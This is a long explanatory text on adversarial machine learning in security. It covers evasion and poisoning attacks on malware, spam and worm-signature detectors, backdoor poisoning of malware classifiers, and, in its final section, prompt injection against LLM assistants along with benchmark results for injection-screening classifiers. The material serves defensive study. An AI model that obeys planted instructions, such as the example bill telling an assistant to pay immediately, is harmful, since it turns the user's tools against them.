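Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare seven models at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The models trained on 11,876 images of 784 pixels each. They then looked for the smallest change that would fool each model on 100 test images that all seven had classified correctly. They measured change in four ways: the number of pixels altered, the total change in brightness, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel.

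| Model | Error rate before attack | How the researchers found the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 1.5% each | Exact solver |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact solver |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact solver |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact solver |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate search |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.25% | Approximate search |

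The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool by all four measures, despite being among the most accurate. The support vector machine with a curved boundary appeared to be the hardest. One linear model was much easier to fool than the other because its training had concentrated the weight on a few pixels.

The neural network and the curved support vector machine may be weaker than they look, because they were attacked with an approximate search, as the table's last column shows. Such a search can miss smaller changes, as the stalled search on PDFs did. This doesn't explain the trees' poor result, because the linear models and the ensemble of linear classifiers were attacked with the same solver as the trees, an exact one, and did better. The trees probably did worse because a tiny change to a pixel just above a tree's cut-off can send the input to a different leaf, which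 may hold a very different number.

### What a ranking on digits says about security

The digit study shows that high accuracy does not imply robustness and that avoiding neural networks is not enough to protect a classifier. It is much weaker evidence about which type of security detector is hardest to fool. Many security features are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change them slightly. For such features, total change and straight-line distance depend only on how many features changed, and the largest change to any one feature is always 1, so only the number of changes is informative. The trees did badly by that measure too, but the result may not carry over to security detectors, because pixels can vary independently, whereas adding one object to a file often alters many features together.

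At least one experiment on real files had the opposite result. When Xu and colleagues evolved malicious PDFs, evading the random forest took about three times as long per file as evading the support vector machine with a curved boundary. Because the two detectors used different features, this doesn't show that random forests are stronger, only that a ranking of model types on one task may not hold on another.

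Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to strengthen the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they used a faster, approximate version of their attack to alter up to 28 pixels in every training image, then trained on the altered images with the correct labels. Across 1,000 rounds, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images. The trees had to be deeper, but the error rate on the 1,990 test images fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one mistake.

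The strengthened model became the most robust in the study when measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change. This result also comes from an approximate search, because the solver could no longer finish within a day. By the other three measures, the model became easier to fool than the original boosted trees. Training against attacks that change a few pixels had made it more sensitive to slight changes across many pixels. A vendor that reports successful hardening against one kind of change has therefore not shown that the detector resists another, and may have made it more vulnerable to that other kind.

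### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

If an input altered to fool one type of model also fools others, an attacker doesn't need to know which type the target uses. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this using images of all ten handwritten digits and five types of model: a neural network, logistic regression (a linear model), a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, and nearest neighbours, which labels an input by the most similar training examples. They altered images to fool each model, then tested them on the others.

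Images made to fool logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The decision tree was the most vulnerable model overall, misclassifying 47% to 89% of the altered images depending on which model they were made to fool. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying 1% to 38%. Having all five models vote helped only partly, since images made to fool logistic regression still fooled the combined vote 44% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others, which probably made its images less effective against other models.

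Papernot and colleagues then trained copies of each model on its outputs. Neural-network copies agreed with most of the originals on 77% to 83% of test images, but with the decision tree on only 48%. The decision tree was the hardest model to copy, but it was also the easiest to fool with images crafted against other models. A vendor therefore can't argue that a detector is safe just because it is hard to copy.

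The researchers also trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine learning services, then attacked them without access to their internals. They used 800 queries to build a copy of each classifier, then used the copies to produce images that fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%. These classifiers weren't security products, and every model in the study took the same pixels as input.

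Security detectors differ from digit classifiers in two ways, one that makes it easier for a disguise that fools one model to fool another, and one that makes it harder. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, disguises that aim for a particular wrong label rarely get that label from other models, while those that aim for any wrong label often carry over. A detector with two labels has only one wrong label, so an attacker doesn't have to aim for a particular one. But detectors often measure different features of the same file, which is why the PDFs that evaded PDFrate in the study by Xu and colleagues hardly ever evaded Hidost.

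### From a list of features to a working file

All these calculations, like the theory of probing, produce a list of feature values that may not match any working file. A detector computes features from a file, and that computation usually can't be reversed.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions that a realistic attack must meet. The attacker can use only changes that can be automated. The altered file must keep its malicious behaviour and look plausible to a human inspector. The changes must also survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that never runs. Even an attack that meets these conditions may add features the attacker doesn't want, because code that contains one useful feature usually contains others. The researchers call these side-effect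 features, and some of them may raise the file's maliciousness score.

They tested an attack of this kind on DREBIN, a detector of Android malware. DREBIN is a linear support vector machine that checks whether an app has each of a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN designed to resist evasion. It limits the size of each weight, so an attacker has to change more features to move the score.

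Their program copies working code from benign apps into the malicious app, choosing pieces whose features lower the score. The copied code never runs, but the program hides this from tools that look for unused code. It records every feature that each piece brings with it, including side-effect features. To avoid suspicion, it uses only pieces that add at most one permission, which can't be one that Android classes as dangerous.

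The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a third of them for testing. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). The attack then altered every detected app to evade the detector, except for apps on which a code-analysis tool crashed. This was true for both detectors, but the success rate among all attempts was below 100% because of the crashes. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. The altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but the researchers relied on the attack's design to keep the malicious functions working and did not test them in each app.

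Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended. But the altered apps were not much larger or more complex than those that evaded DREBIN, because one piece of inserted code can change many features at once. Counting changed features therefore overstated how well Sec-SVM was protected. In the mail filter, the equivalent would be a scammer changing many features at once by pasting in a stock paragraph that contains "thanks", "meeting" and a dozen other harmless words.

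Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier program by Yang and colleagues, which also moved code around inside Android apps, broke most of the apps it altered, typically after ten or so changes. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changes on average, so that program would probably have failed against it. The need to keep apps working was an obstacle to this earlier attack because editing them reliably was difficult, and a better editing program later removed that obstacle.

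### Windows malware detectors built on trees

Most research on Windows malware uses EMBER, a public collection of features from about a million files, published in 2018 with a detector made of boosted trees. The detector examines a file without running it, using features such as the file's size, the system functions it uses, the text it contains and how often each byte value occurs. An attacker can't freely edit a compiled program but can append data, add unused sections, or pack the program, which means compressing it so that it unpacks itself when it starts.

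In 2018, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to choose among such changes by trial and error, rewarding it whenever a file got past a boosted-tree detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) summarises the results. On 200 files it had not trained on, the program succeeded between 10% and 24% of the time, depending on the source of the malware. Choosing changes at random did only about two percentage points worse. These rates are far below the 100% that Kantchelian's exact method guarantees when features can vary freely, probably in large part because the set of safe edits is limited.

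Later programs did better against EMBER's detector. Košťál and Jureček cite success rates of 54% for AMG, which focuses on keeping the altered files fully functional, and 99% for MalwareTotal, which has a much larger set of edits. Each program's developers measured its success rate themselves, and the conditions differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much keeping files functional lowers an attacker's success rate.

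Edits tuned to evade one detector often worked poorly against others. AMG's success rate fell from 54% against EMBER's trees to 11% against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and to an average of 2% against commercial antivirus products. Random edits did better against the commercial products, getting 12% of files past them. They also did better than Anderson's trained program on one set of files, reducing the median number of antivirus engines that detected a file from 54 to 16 out of 65, while the trained program reduced it to 26. Both programs had probably learned to exploit quirks of the detector they were trained against.

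AMG had been tuned against decision trees, so its lower success against MalConv, a neural network, doesn't show that neural networks are harder to fool. Košťál and Jureček also ran GAMMA, which had been tuned against MalConv, and on one of their two malware collections it lowered EMBER's scores more than the programs that had targeted EMBER directly. GAMMA added whole sections from benign programs, which made the average file more than ten times its original size. A defender might notice this growth, though a detector that relies only on the classifier's score would miss it.

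A public contest in 2019 gave a more direct comparison. Entrants had to alter 50 malicious Windows programs to evade three detectors, and were given full details of each: EMBER's boosted trees and two neural networks that read raw bytes. An altered program counted only if it behaved the same way as the original in a sandbox. At least one team got all 50 past all three detectors, so both types of model could be evaded. In the 2020 and 2021 contests, which Microsoft helped to sponsor, entrants could also submit their own detectors for others to attack.

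### The Cylance bypass

The best-known evasion of a commercial product used one of the simplest edits, appending text to a file. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had got malware past Cylance's antivirus, whose main selling point was its machine learning model. They had noticed that the product was strongly biased towards a particular video game, so they copied text from the game's program file and appended it to malicious files. Most of the files they tried then received benign scores. Appended text doesn't affect how a program runs, so the researchers didn't need to do anything else to keep the malware working.

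BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance earlier that year, disputed that this was a universal bypass and said it affected one of several components in the product. It changed the feature-extraction software to detect this kind of tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on a score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes address the cause more directly than blocking the game's text would have. They also show that the weakness lay in which features the detector measured and how heavily it weighted them, which can go wrong in any type of model.

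### Newer training data

Two detectors of the same type can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack programs on two collections of real malware and kept the most successful version of each file. EMBER's 2018 detector caught 18,750 of the 44,607 original files in one collection, and the attacks got 98% of those past it. It caught 25,204 of the 34,327 files in the other, and the attacks got 92% of those past it. The researchers did not check whether the altered files still worked, and they acknowledge that attack programs sometimes produce broken ones. One program, Pesidious, sometimes returned the same output for several different inputs or returned a file unchanged.

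The old detector missed 58% of one collection before any attack, so it was an easy target. The researchers also used a detector from EMBER2024, a successor that trains boosted trees on more recent files and a larger set of features. It caught 97.6% of the first collection's original files, and the attack programs had relatively little success against it. Both detectors are boosted trees, so the type of model can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the training data and the features. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study also resisted the attacks well, but several less prominent products did not.

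Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built the newer collection, *EMBER2024*, from 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained the detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12, as a vendor would have to. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.5% of the malicious files.

A separate test set contained 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first, but that at least five detected when they rescanned the files a month or more later. The detector was much worse at distinguishing these files from benign ones. When a malicious file is paired with a benign file, the malicious one should get the higher score. It didn't in about 0.3% of pairs using the ordinary malicious test files, and in about 4.6% of pairs using the initially undetected ones.

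Joyce and colleagues prefer a measure that also reflects how many of the flagged files are really malicious, on which a perfect detector scores 1. By that measure, the detector's score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the test with initially undetected files. Part of the fall is due to the higher proportion of benign files, since the ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and benign files and the second had about 48 benign files for every malicious one. But the detector scored 0.899 on a test that combined the same benign files with 2,709 files from new malware families, even though malicious files were rarer still. The initially undetected files are therefore also harder to recognise.

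Joyce and colleagues tested only boosted trees, so their results can't show whether a neural network would have done better. The files are also not adaptive attacks on this detector. Whoever wrote them may have been trying to get past antivirus products in general, or may just have written something new. A detector that often misses these files can be evaded even by people who haven't studied it, and an attacker with a copy of it could combine the same files with the edits that defeated its predecessor.

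## Corrupting the data from which a detector learns

The scammer can also change the filter instead of his message. A deterministic filter gives the same answer to the same message only until its owner updates it, and the owner has to update it because fraud and ordinary mail change. Suppose the owner refits the weights every month and counts every delivered message that nobody reports as legitimate. A harmless note that mentions an invoice scores 3.0, so the filter delivers it, and few people would report it. If the scammer sends enough of these notes, "invoice" becomes more common in the legitimate examples, and its weight falls from 3.0 to 0.4 at the next update. His original message now scores 0.4 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.9 and reaches the accountant.

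He may not need many notes. If the filter calculates its weights as naive Bayes does, a weight of 3.0 means that "invoice" is about 20 times as common in fraud as in legitimate mail, because the natural log of 20 is about 3.0. Suppose the word appears in 10% of the fraudulent examples and in 5 of the 1,000 legitimate ones. Adding 67 notes raises the legitimate count to 72 out of 1,067, or 6.7%, which lowers the weight to log(10/6.7), or about 0.4. If the word were four times as common in both kinds of mail, he would need about 340 notes.

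Poisoning can also make a detector block legitimate traffic. If someone sends obvious junk mail full of the word "thanks", the next update may raise that word's weight from −2.0 to 0. The filter then blocks a genuine bill from a supplier that contains a link and the word "thanks". An attacker might do this to stop one particular message, or to cause so many false positives that the owner switches the filter off.

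### Making a spam filter block ordinary mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this second kind of poisoning on SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The simulated attacker could write the body of his messages but not the headers. The filter always learned his messages correctly as spam, so the attack didn't need false labels.

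Before some smoothing, SpamBayes gives each word the score

P(word | spam) / (P(word | spam) + P(word | legitimate mail))

It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most telling words. It labels the message spam if the combined score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

The simplest attack is to send spam that contains an entire vocabulary, which raises the spam score of every word in it. The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of online discussions. The attack messages made up about 1% of the training data and caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

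The attack was less subtle than the figure of 1% makes it seem. When the researchers added 204 attack messages, those messages contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail combined. Excluding enormous messages from training would have stopped this version. Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they did not test how much damage a smaller attack would do.

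A second attack blocks one expected message and needs much less text. For example, a dishonest contractor could send the victim spam that contains the names of rival companies and their products, so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. The researchers simulated this with 20 target messages and a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words and sent 300 messages (6% of the mailbox, although the paper prints 16%) changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

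### Misleading a program that writes signatures

Worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, can infect a network faster than people can write signatures for them, so several research groups built programs to write the signatures automatically. One of these, Polygraph, collects suspicious traffic, for example from decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to contact. A worm can vary most of its content from copy to copy, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the attack to work. To find those bytes, Polygraph looks for strings that are common in the suspicious traffic and rare in normal traffic.

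Polygraph's finished signature looks like a rule that a person might have written, but the worm's author supplied the examples it was learned from. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy message with every real attack. The decoy can't infect anything and lacks the worm's fixed bytes, but it shares some random strings with the copy it accompanies. Polygraph groups similar messages before it writes signatures, and it favors groups whose shared strings rarely occur in normal traffic. It therefore tends to group each copy of the worm with its own decoy instead of with the other copies, and the fixed bytes are left out of the signature.

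Polygraph can also generate signatures that add up a score for each string, much like the mail filter. To mislead these, the attacker fills the decoys with overlapping fragments of a string that appears in 5% to 20% of normal requests, such as the name of a browser version. Polygraph scores each fragment separately, so a normal request that contains the whole string gets the sum of all their scores. In one test, the highest threshold that caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of normal requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

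Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope when 80% of the suspicious traffic was irrelevant. The software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues built their own version from the published description and tried to defeat all three of its signature types at once. With one decoy per worm, which made half the suspicious traffic irrelevant, they succeeded in 44% of trials with one set of strings and 20% with another. With two decoys per worm, they succeeded in 62% and 85% respectively. An operator can use all three signature types together, and defeating them all in most trials took two decoys. Perdisci and colleagues describe one decoy as enough most of the time, which is true of most of the signature types individually.

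An operator could keep decoys out by collecting only traffic that actually takes over a closely monitored machine. But Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that a worm can mislead Polygraph even when every example is a real attack with the correct label. One type of Polygraph signature matches only traffic that contains every string the collected copies share. The attacker puts 400 unnecessary strings in each copy of the worm, and they all end up in the signature. He then omits one of them from later copies, so the signature no longer matches. When Polygraph issues a corrected signature, he omits another, and he can do this 400 times.

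In one model, a worm spread among a million vulnerable machines while Polygraph watched 1,000 addresses and distributed each new signature instantly. Without the extra strings, the worm infected 4,990 machines (0.5%) before a correct signature stopped it, and with them it infected 330,000 (33%). These figures are calculated, and the assumption of instant distribution favours the defender.

A simpler version doesn't require the author to know when a new signature comes out. Each copy of the worm includes each unnecessary string with probability p. If there are α such strings and Polygraph has collected s copies, the expected share of new copies that the signature misses is

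1 − p^(α·pˢ)

If each of 400 strings appears in a copy with probability 0.995, about 242 of them will by chance appear in all 100 collected copies, so the signature will require all 242. Only about 30% of new copies contain them all, so the signature misses about 70%. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula by running Polygraph's method on a real exploit to which they had added 400 strings.

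Hamsa, a later system with a better design, reduced the problem. It stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false positives, and under the same conditions it missed only 5% of new copies. But *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proved lower bounds on how many mistakes an attacker can force on systems that build signatures from lists of required features.

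Automatically generated signatures can also block legitimate traffic. Nelson and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on another system, Autograph, which writes blocking rules from the traffic of machines that behave suspiciously. The attacker's machine behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to watch it, then sends messages that resemble legitimate requests. Autograph writes rules that match those messages and block real users.

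### Moving a boundary

For some classifiers, an attacker can calculate the most damaging example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell handwritten 7s from 1s. Their attack takes an image of a 7, labels it as a 1, and adjusts its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors on a separate set of images. After each step, the attack recalculates the classifier.

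In the runs the researchers show, adding one such image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. A mislabelled image without the adjustments raised it much less. But these runs were illustrations, and the results varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random samples. The training set was also tiny, and the attacker knew all of it and could choose a false label. The researchers say it is generally unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the training set, but they suggest that he could use similar data of his own instead.

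Anomaly detectors that keep learning are vulnerable to a slower attack. Suppose a detector represents each input as a point and accepts it if it lies within a distance r of the average of normal traffic. Each time the detector accepts an input, it moves the average one thousandth of the way towards that input. An attacker who wants to send something that lies 6r from the average first sends harmless inputs at the edge of the accepted region, always in the direction of his attack. Each one moves the average by r/1,000, so after 5,000 of them the average has moved by 5r and the detector accepts the attack.

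That calculation assumes that all the traffic comes from the attacker. Legitimate traffic pulls the average back, and the further the average has moved, the harder it pulls. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs, the two effects balance once the average has moved by

r × ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic can move the detector's average by at most a ninth of r, the radius within which it accepts inputs, however long he continues. This limit holds only while the detector still accepts the legitimate inputs, because rejected inputs no longer affect the average. The detector's owner can preserve the limit by stopping updates when false positives rise. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, by Kloft and Laskov, derives bounds on this type of attack for attackers with full or limited control of the traffic, and for detectors with a cap on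 false positives.

Some detectors monitor many network connections at once using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic. They flag whatever those patterns don't explain. An attacker can add useless traffic that varies in the same way as his planned attack, starting with a little and adding more before each retraining, until the detector has learned that variation as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, evaluated ways of poisoning such a detector and developed a defence based on robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't move far.

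The median is the most familiar robust statistic. If nine readings are 100 and an attacker makes the tenth 1,000, the mean rises from 100 to 190 but the median is still 100. This protection works against small amounts of poisoned data, but an attacker who controls more than half of the readings can set the median too.

Owners can also estimate in advance how much poisoning a detector would withstand. For three common methods, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives estimates of the minimum number of harmless samples an attacker would have to add before the detector accepted his attack. An attack that already resembles normal traffic requires fewer added samples.

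### Backdoors in malware classifiers

The attacks on SpamBayes did enough damage for users to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned detector works normally except on files that carry a mark the attacker chose. Severi, Meyer and colleagues tested backdoors on several types of malware detector in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020).

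The mark is a particular combination of feature values, such as certain sizes and counts in a Windows program. The attacker adds it to harmless programs and uploads them to a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines, which correctly label the programs benign. Security companies train their own detectors on labelled files from such services, and these detectors learn that the mark is a sign of a benign file. The attacker then adds the same mark to his malware.

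The researchers chose the mark using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushes a classifier towards one label or the other. In one strategy, they picked influential features and gave them values for which the classifier has little evidence either way. In a stealthier strategy, they copied a combination of values that already occurs in many benign files.

The researchers also limited the attacker to changes he could make to real files. For Windows programs, he could change only 17 of the 2,351 features in the EMBER collection. The table gives the share of marked malware that the detectors still caught. For the Windows detectors, the researchers counted only malware that an unpoisoned detector had caught, so the figure without poisoning would be 100%.

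| Detector | Files | Share of training data poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Windows programs | 1% | 59% |
| Neural network | Windows programs | 1% | 41% |
| Random forest | PDFs | 1.5% | 21% |
| Linear support vector machine | Android apps | 2% | 43% |

In the first two rows, which use the same strategy, the neural network did worse than the trees. When the attacker could set any feature, the trees did worse. A mark of only eight features then reduced their detection rate to less than 3%, while the attacker needed a larger mark against the neural network.

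Poisoning reduced the boosted trees' accuracy on unmarked files by less than 0.1% on average and hardly increased their false positives. A vendor that reran its usual tests after the update would therefore see nothing wrong. The attacker also didn't need access to the vendor's model. When the researchers chose the mark using a different model with the same features, both Windows detectors still missed more than 40% of the marked malware.

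The main obstacle for a real attacker is probably the number of files needed. In the Windows experiments, 1% of the training data was 6,000 files, but Severi and colleagues say that commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of examples, so 1% would be between a hundred thousand and several million files. An attacker could automate the uploads, but a service might notice so many from one source. Adding the mark also broke some of the malware. Between 61% and 66% of the malicious programs that the researchers successfully marked kept their malicious behaviour.

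The same uploads are more useful to an attacker when companies share a data source, because each marked file can reach every company that trains on the service's data. Combining the verdicts of many antivirus engines to label the files doesn't help, since the labels are already correct. Buying products from two vendors also gives less protection than it seems to if both products are trained on the same files and measure similar features.

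These results all come from laboratory experiments. They show how much data an attacker would have to control, but they don't measure how often attackers poison detectors that are in use.

### Rules that people write

If people write all of a detector's rules and it takes no data from outsiders, nobody can poison it by supplying examples. This advantage comes from the lack of outside input rather than from determinism, since SpamBayes and the malware classifiers are also deterministic between updates and can still be poisoned.

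Few rule sets are that isolated, though. Rule writers study attacks and respond to complaints, both of which come from outside. For example, maintainers add exclusions in response to false alerts, so anyone who can trigger false alerts has some influence over them. An attacker might repeatedly set off a rule with harmless commands, hoping the maintainers will exempt the program he plans to use. He would have to fool a human maintainer, who may ask why the alerts began.

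Attackers can also use a scanner's existing signatures to make it act against harmless data. Wressnegger and colleagues (2017) did this to antivirus products after inferring their signatures. An antivirus signature may be only a short string of bytes, and a scanner may delete or lock a file that contains it. An attacker can trigger this response by getting the string into a file that matters to the victim, such as a log or a mailbox. The result resembles the attacks that make filters block legitimate mail, but this isn't poisoning, because the rules stay the same. A vendor can reduce the risk by writing signatures that also check what kind of file contains the string and where.

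### Checking examples before learning from them

Lakera says its product learns from attempted attacks. If a product uses these inputs only as examples of malicious text, an attacker can't easily train it to accept attacks. But the attacker may still be able to train it to block harmless inputs, as in the attack on SpamBayes, by filling obvious attacks with phrases that ordinary customers use. Buyers should ask who checks the labels and whether one customer's traffic can change the detector for all the others.

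Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before training on it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares the two filters on 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples. If adding the message causes too many new errors, the owner discards it. In a preliminary test, RONI identified every message from the whole-vocabulary attacks and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

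On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. But RONI did not catch attacks aimed at a single expected message. That message hasn't arrived yet, so the 50 test messages may show no effect.

The researchers also tried recalculating the thresholds after each round of training, because they expected poisoning to raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

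Severi and colleagues tested three ways of finding marked files in the training data. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. Against boosted trees poisoned with the less stealthy strategies, it removed all 6,000 marked files and restored the detection rate to 99%, but it also removed about 11,000 harmless files. It worked only after the researchers reduced the data to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the marked files.

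Against the stealthier strategy, the isolation forest found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned samples. The boosted trees still caught 83% of the marked malware, so the attack that was hardest to remove was also the weakest. Defenders can't rely on this trade-off, because the same strategy reduced detection to 21% for PDFs and 43% for Android apps.

Owners can also accept examples only from trusted sources. Security companies have some trusted files, but they use public services because they need a huge variety of harmless programs, including rare and custom ones. A detector trained only on trusted files would probably raise more false alarms on unusual software. Polygraph's designers suggested another defense, which is to compare worms with normal traffic recorded well before the attack, when the attacker couldn't have known which flaw he would exploit. But Newsome and colleagues point out that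 a patient attacker can plant strings in that traffic first and build them into a worm later.

For worms, Newsome and colleagues recommend running the vulnerable program and observing which parts of a message let the attack succeed. A signature built from those parts would leave out the 400 strings that don't affect the attack. This method is slower and requires a copy of each program being protected. It also has no obvious equivalent for fraudulent mail, where the attack works by persuading a person.

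Determinism helps an owner check an update. If the owner runs the old and new versions of the filter on the same archived messages, any difference in the results must come from the update. The scam that scored 6.5 last month and scores 3.9 today would stand out, and the owner could restore the old weights. The comparison would miss a backdoor, though, because no archived malware carries the attacker's mark until he uses it.

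## Small classifiers that screen input to language models

Suppose the company gives its accountant an LLM assistant that reads incoming mail and schedules payments. The scammer can now address the assistant instead of the accountant by adding to his bill an instruction to pay immediately.

This kind of prompt injection works because an LLM receives its developer's instructions and the text it is working on as a single stream of words and can't reliably tell which to follow. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or in another program's output.

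The company can screen each message before the assistant reads it, and vendors now promote deterministic, non-generative detectors mostly for this purpose. Small classifiers avoid some problems of LLM judges, but in recent tests many missed most attacks that differed from their training data.

### Four kinds of screen

The simplest screens, such as ClawGuard and OpenRouter's detector, check input against hand-written patterns. They miss any wording, language or encoding the patterns don't cover.

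A second kind uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A linear model or tree ensemble then classifies the list. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.764, meaning that it gave the malicious prompt the higher score in 76.4% of malicious–benign pairs. Guessing would get an AUC of 0.5.

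They also report a precision and a detection rate of about 87% each, but these can't be figures for attacks alone, because a classifier with those rates would have a false positive rate of about 4% and an AUC of at least 0.83. The results are consistent if the 87% figures are averages over malicious and benign prompts and the AUC was calculated from the final labels. In that case, the forest caught about 56% of the attacks and flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts. It had a higher AUC than four ready-made text classifiers, but it had trained on prompts from the same collections as the test, and the others presumably had not.

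The third kind is the encoder classifier, a small neural network from the BERT family, such as Protect AI's scanner or Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The fourth is the judge, a general-purpose LLM that receives the text and a question about it, such as whether it contains an injection.

| Kind of screen | Can it obey text in the input? | Gaps in training data or rules | Unfamiliar wording or encoding | Can attackers get a copy? |
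|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | No | Yes, in the rules | Usually misses it | If the rules are public |
| Model on embeddings | No | Yes | Can miss it | If the vendor releases the model |
| Encoder classifier | No | Yes | Can miss it | Often, since many are free to download |
| LLM judge | Yes | Fewer, but results depend on the question | Often copes better | Often the model, but not always the question |

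A copy lets an attacker test messages in private, and disguises that fool one classifier sometimes fool others too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a classifier's score depends on testing it with prompts that resemble its training data. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, combined 18 public collections totaling about 105,000 prompts. The classifiers were linear models that read an LLM's internal activity while it processed a prompt.

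One of these classifiers had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Several collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate model could identify the collection from the same internal activity 89% of the time.

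Fomin also tested two encoder classifiers that anyone can download, and they failed in opposite ways. Protect AI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside data. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the text they would see when protecting an agent, an LLM that uses tools such as a calendar or a payment system. Liu used two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct tool calls for each task. Running these calls without an LLM produced outputs certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and labelled every changed output as malicious. A third test, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

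The table shows the share of attacks that some of the detectors, and two small LLM judges, caught when Liu set each threshold to allow 1% false positives:

| Screen | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
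| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its public training data, which includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, explains much of this difference. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that were not in that data, but those attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document.

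PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an instruction didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Liu found none of the attacks used in the three tests in five of Horizon-Labs' training sources, but those sources did contain other injections planted in documents and tool outputs.

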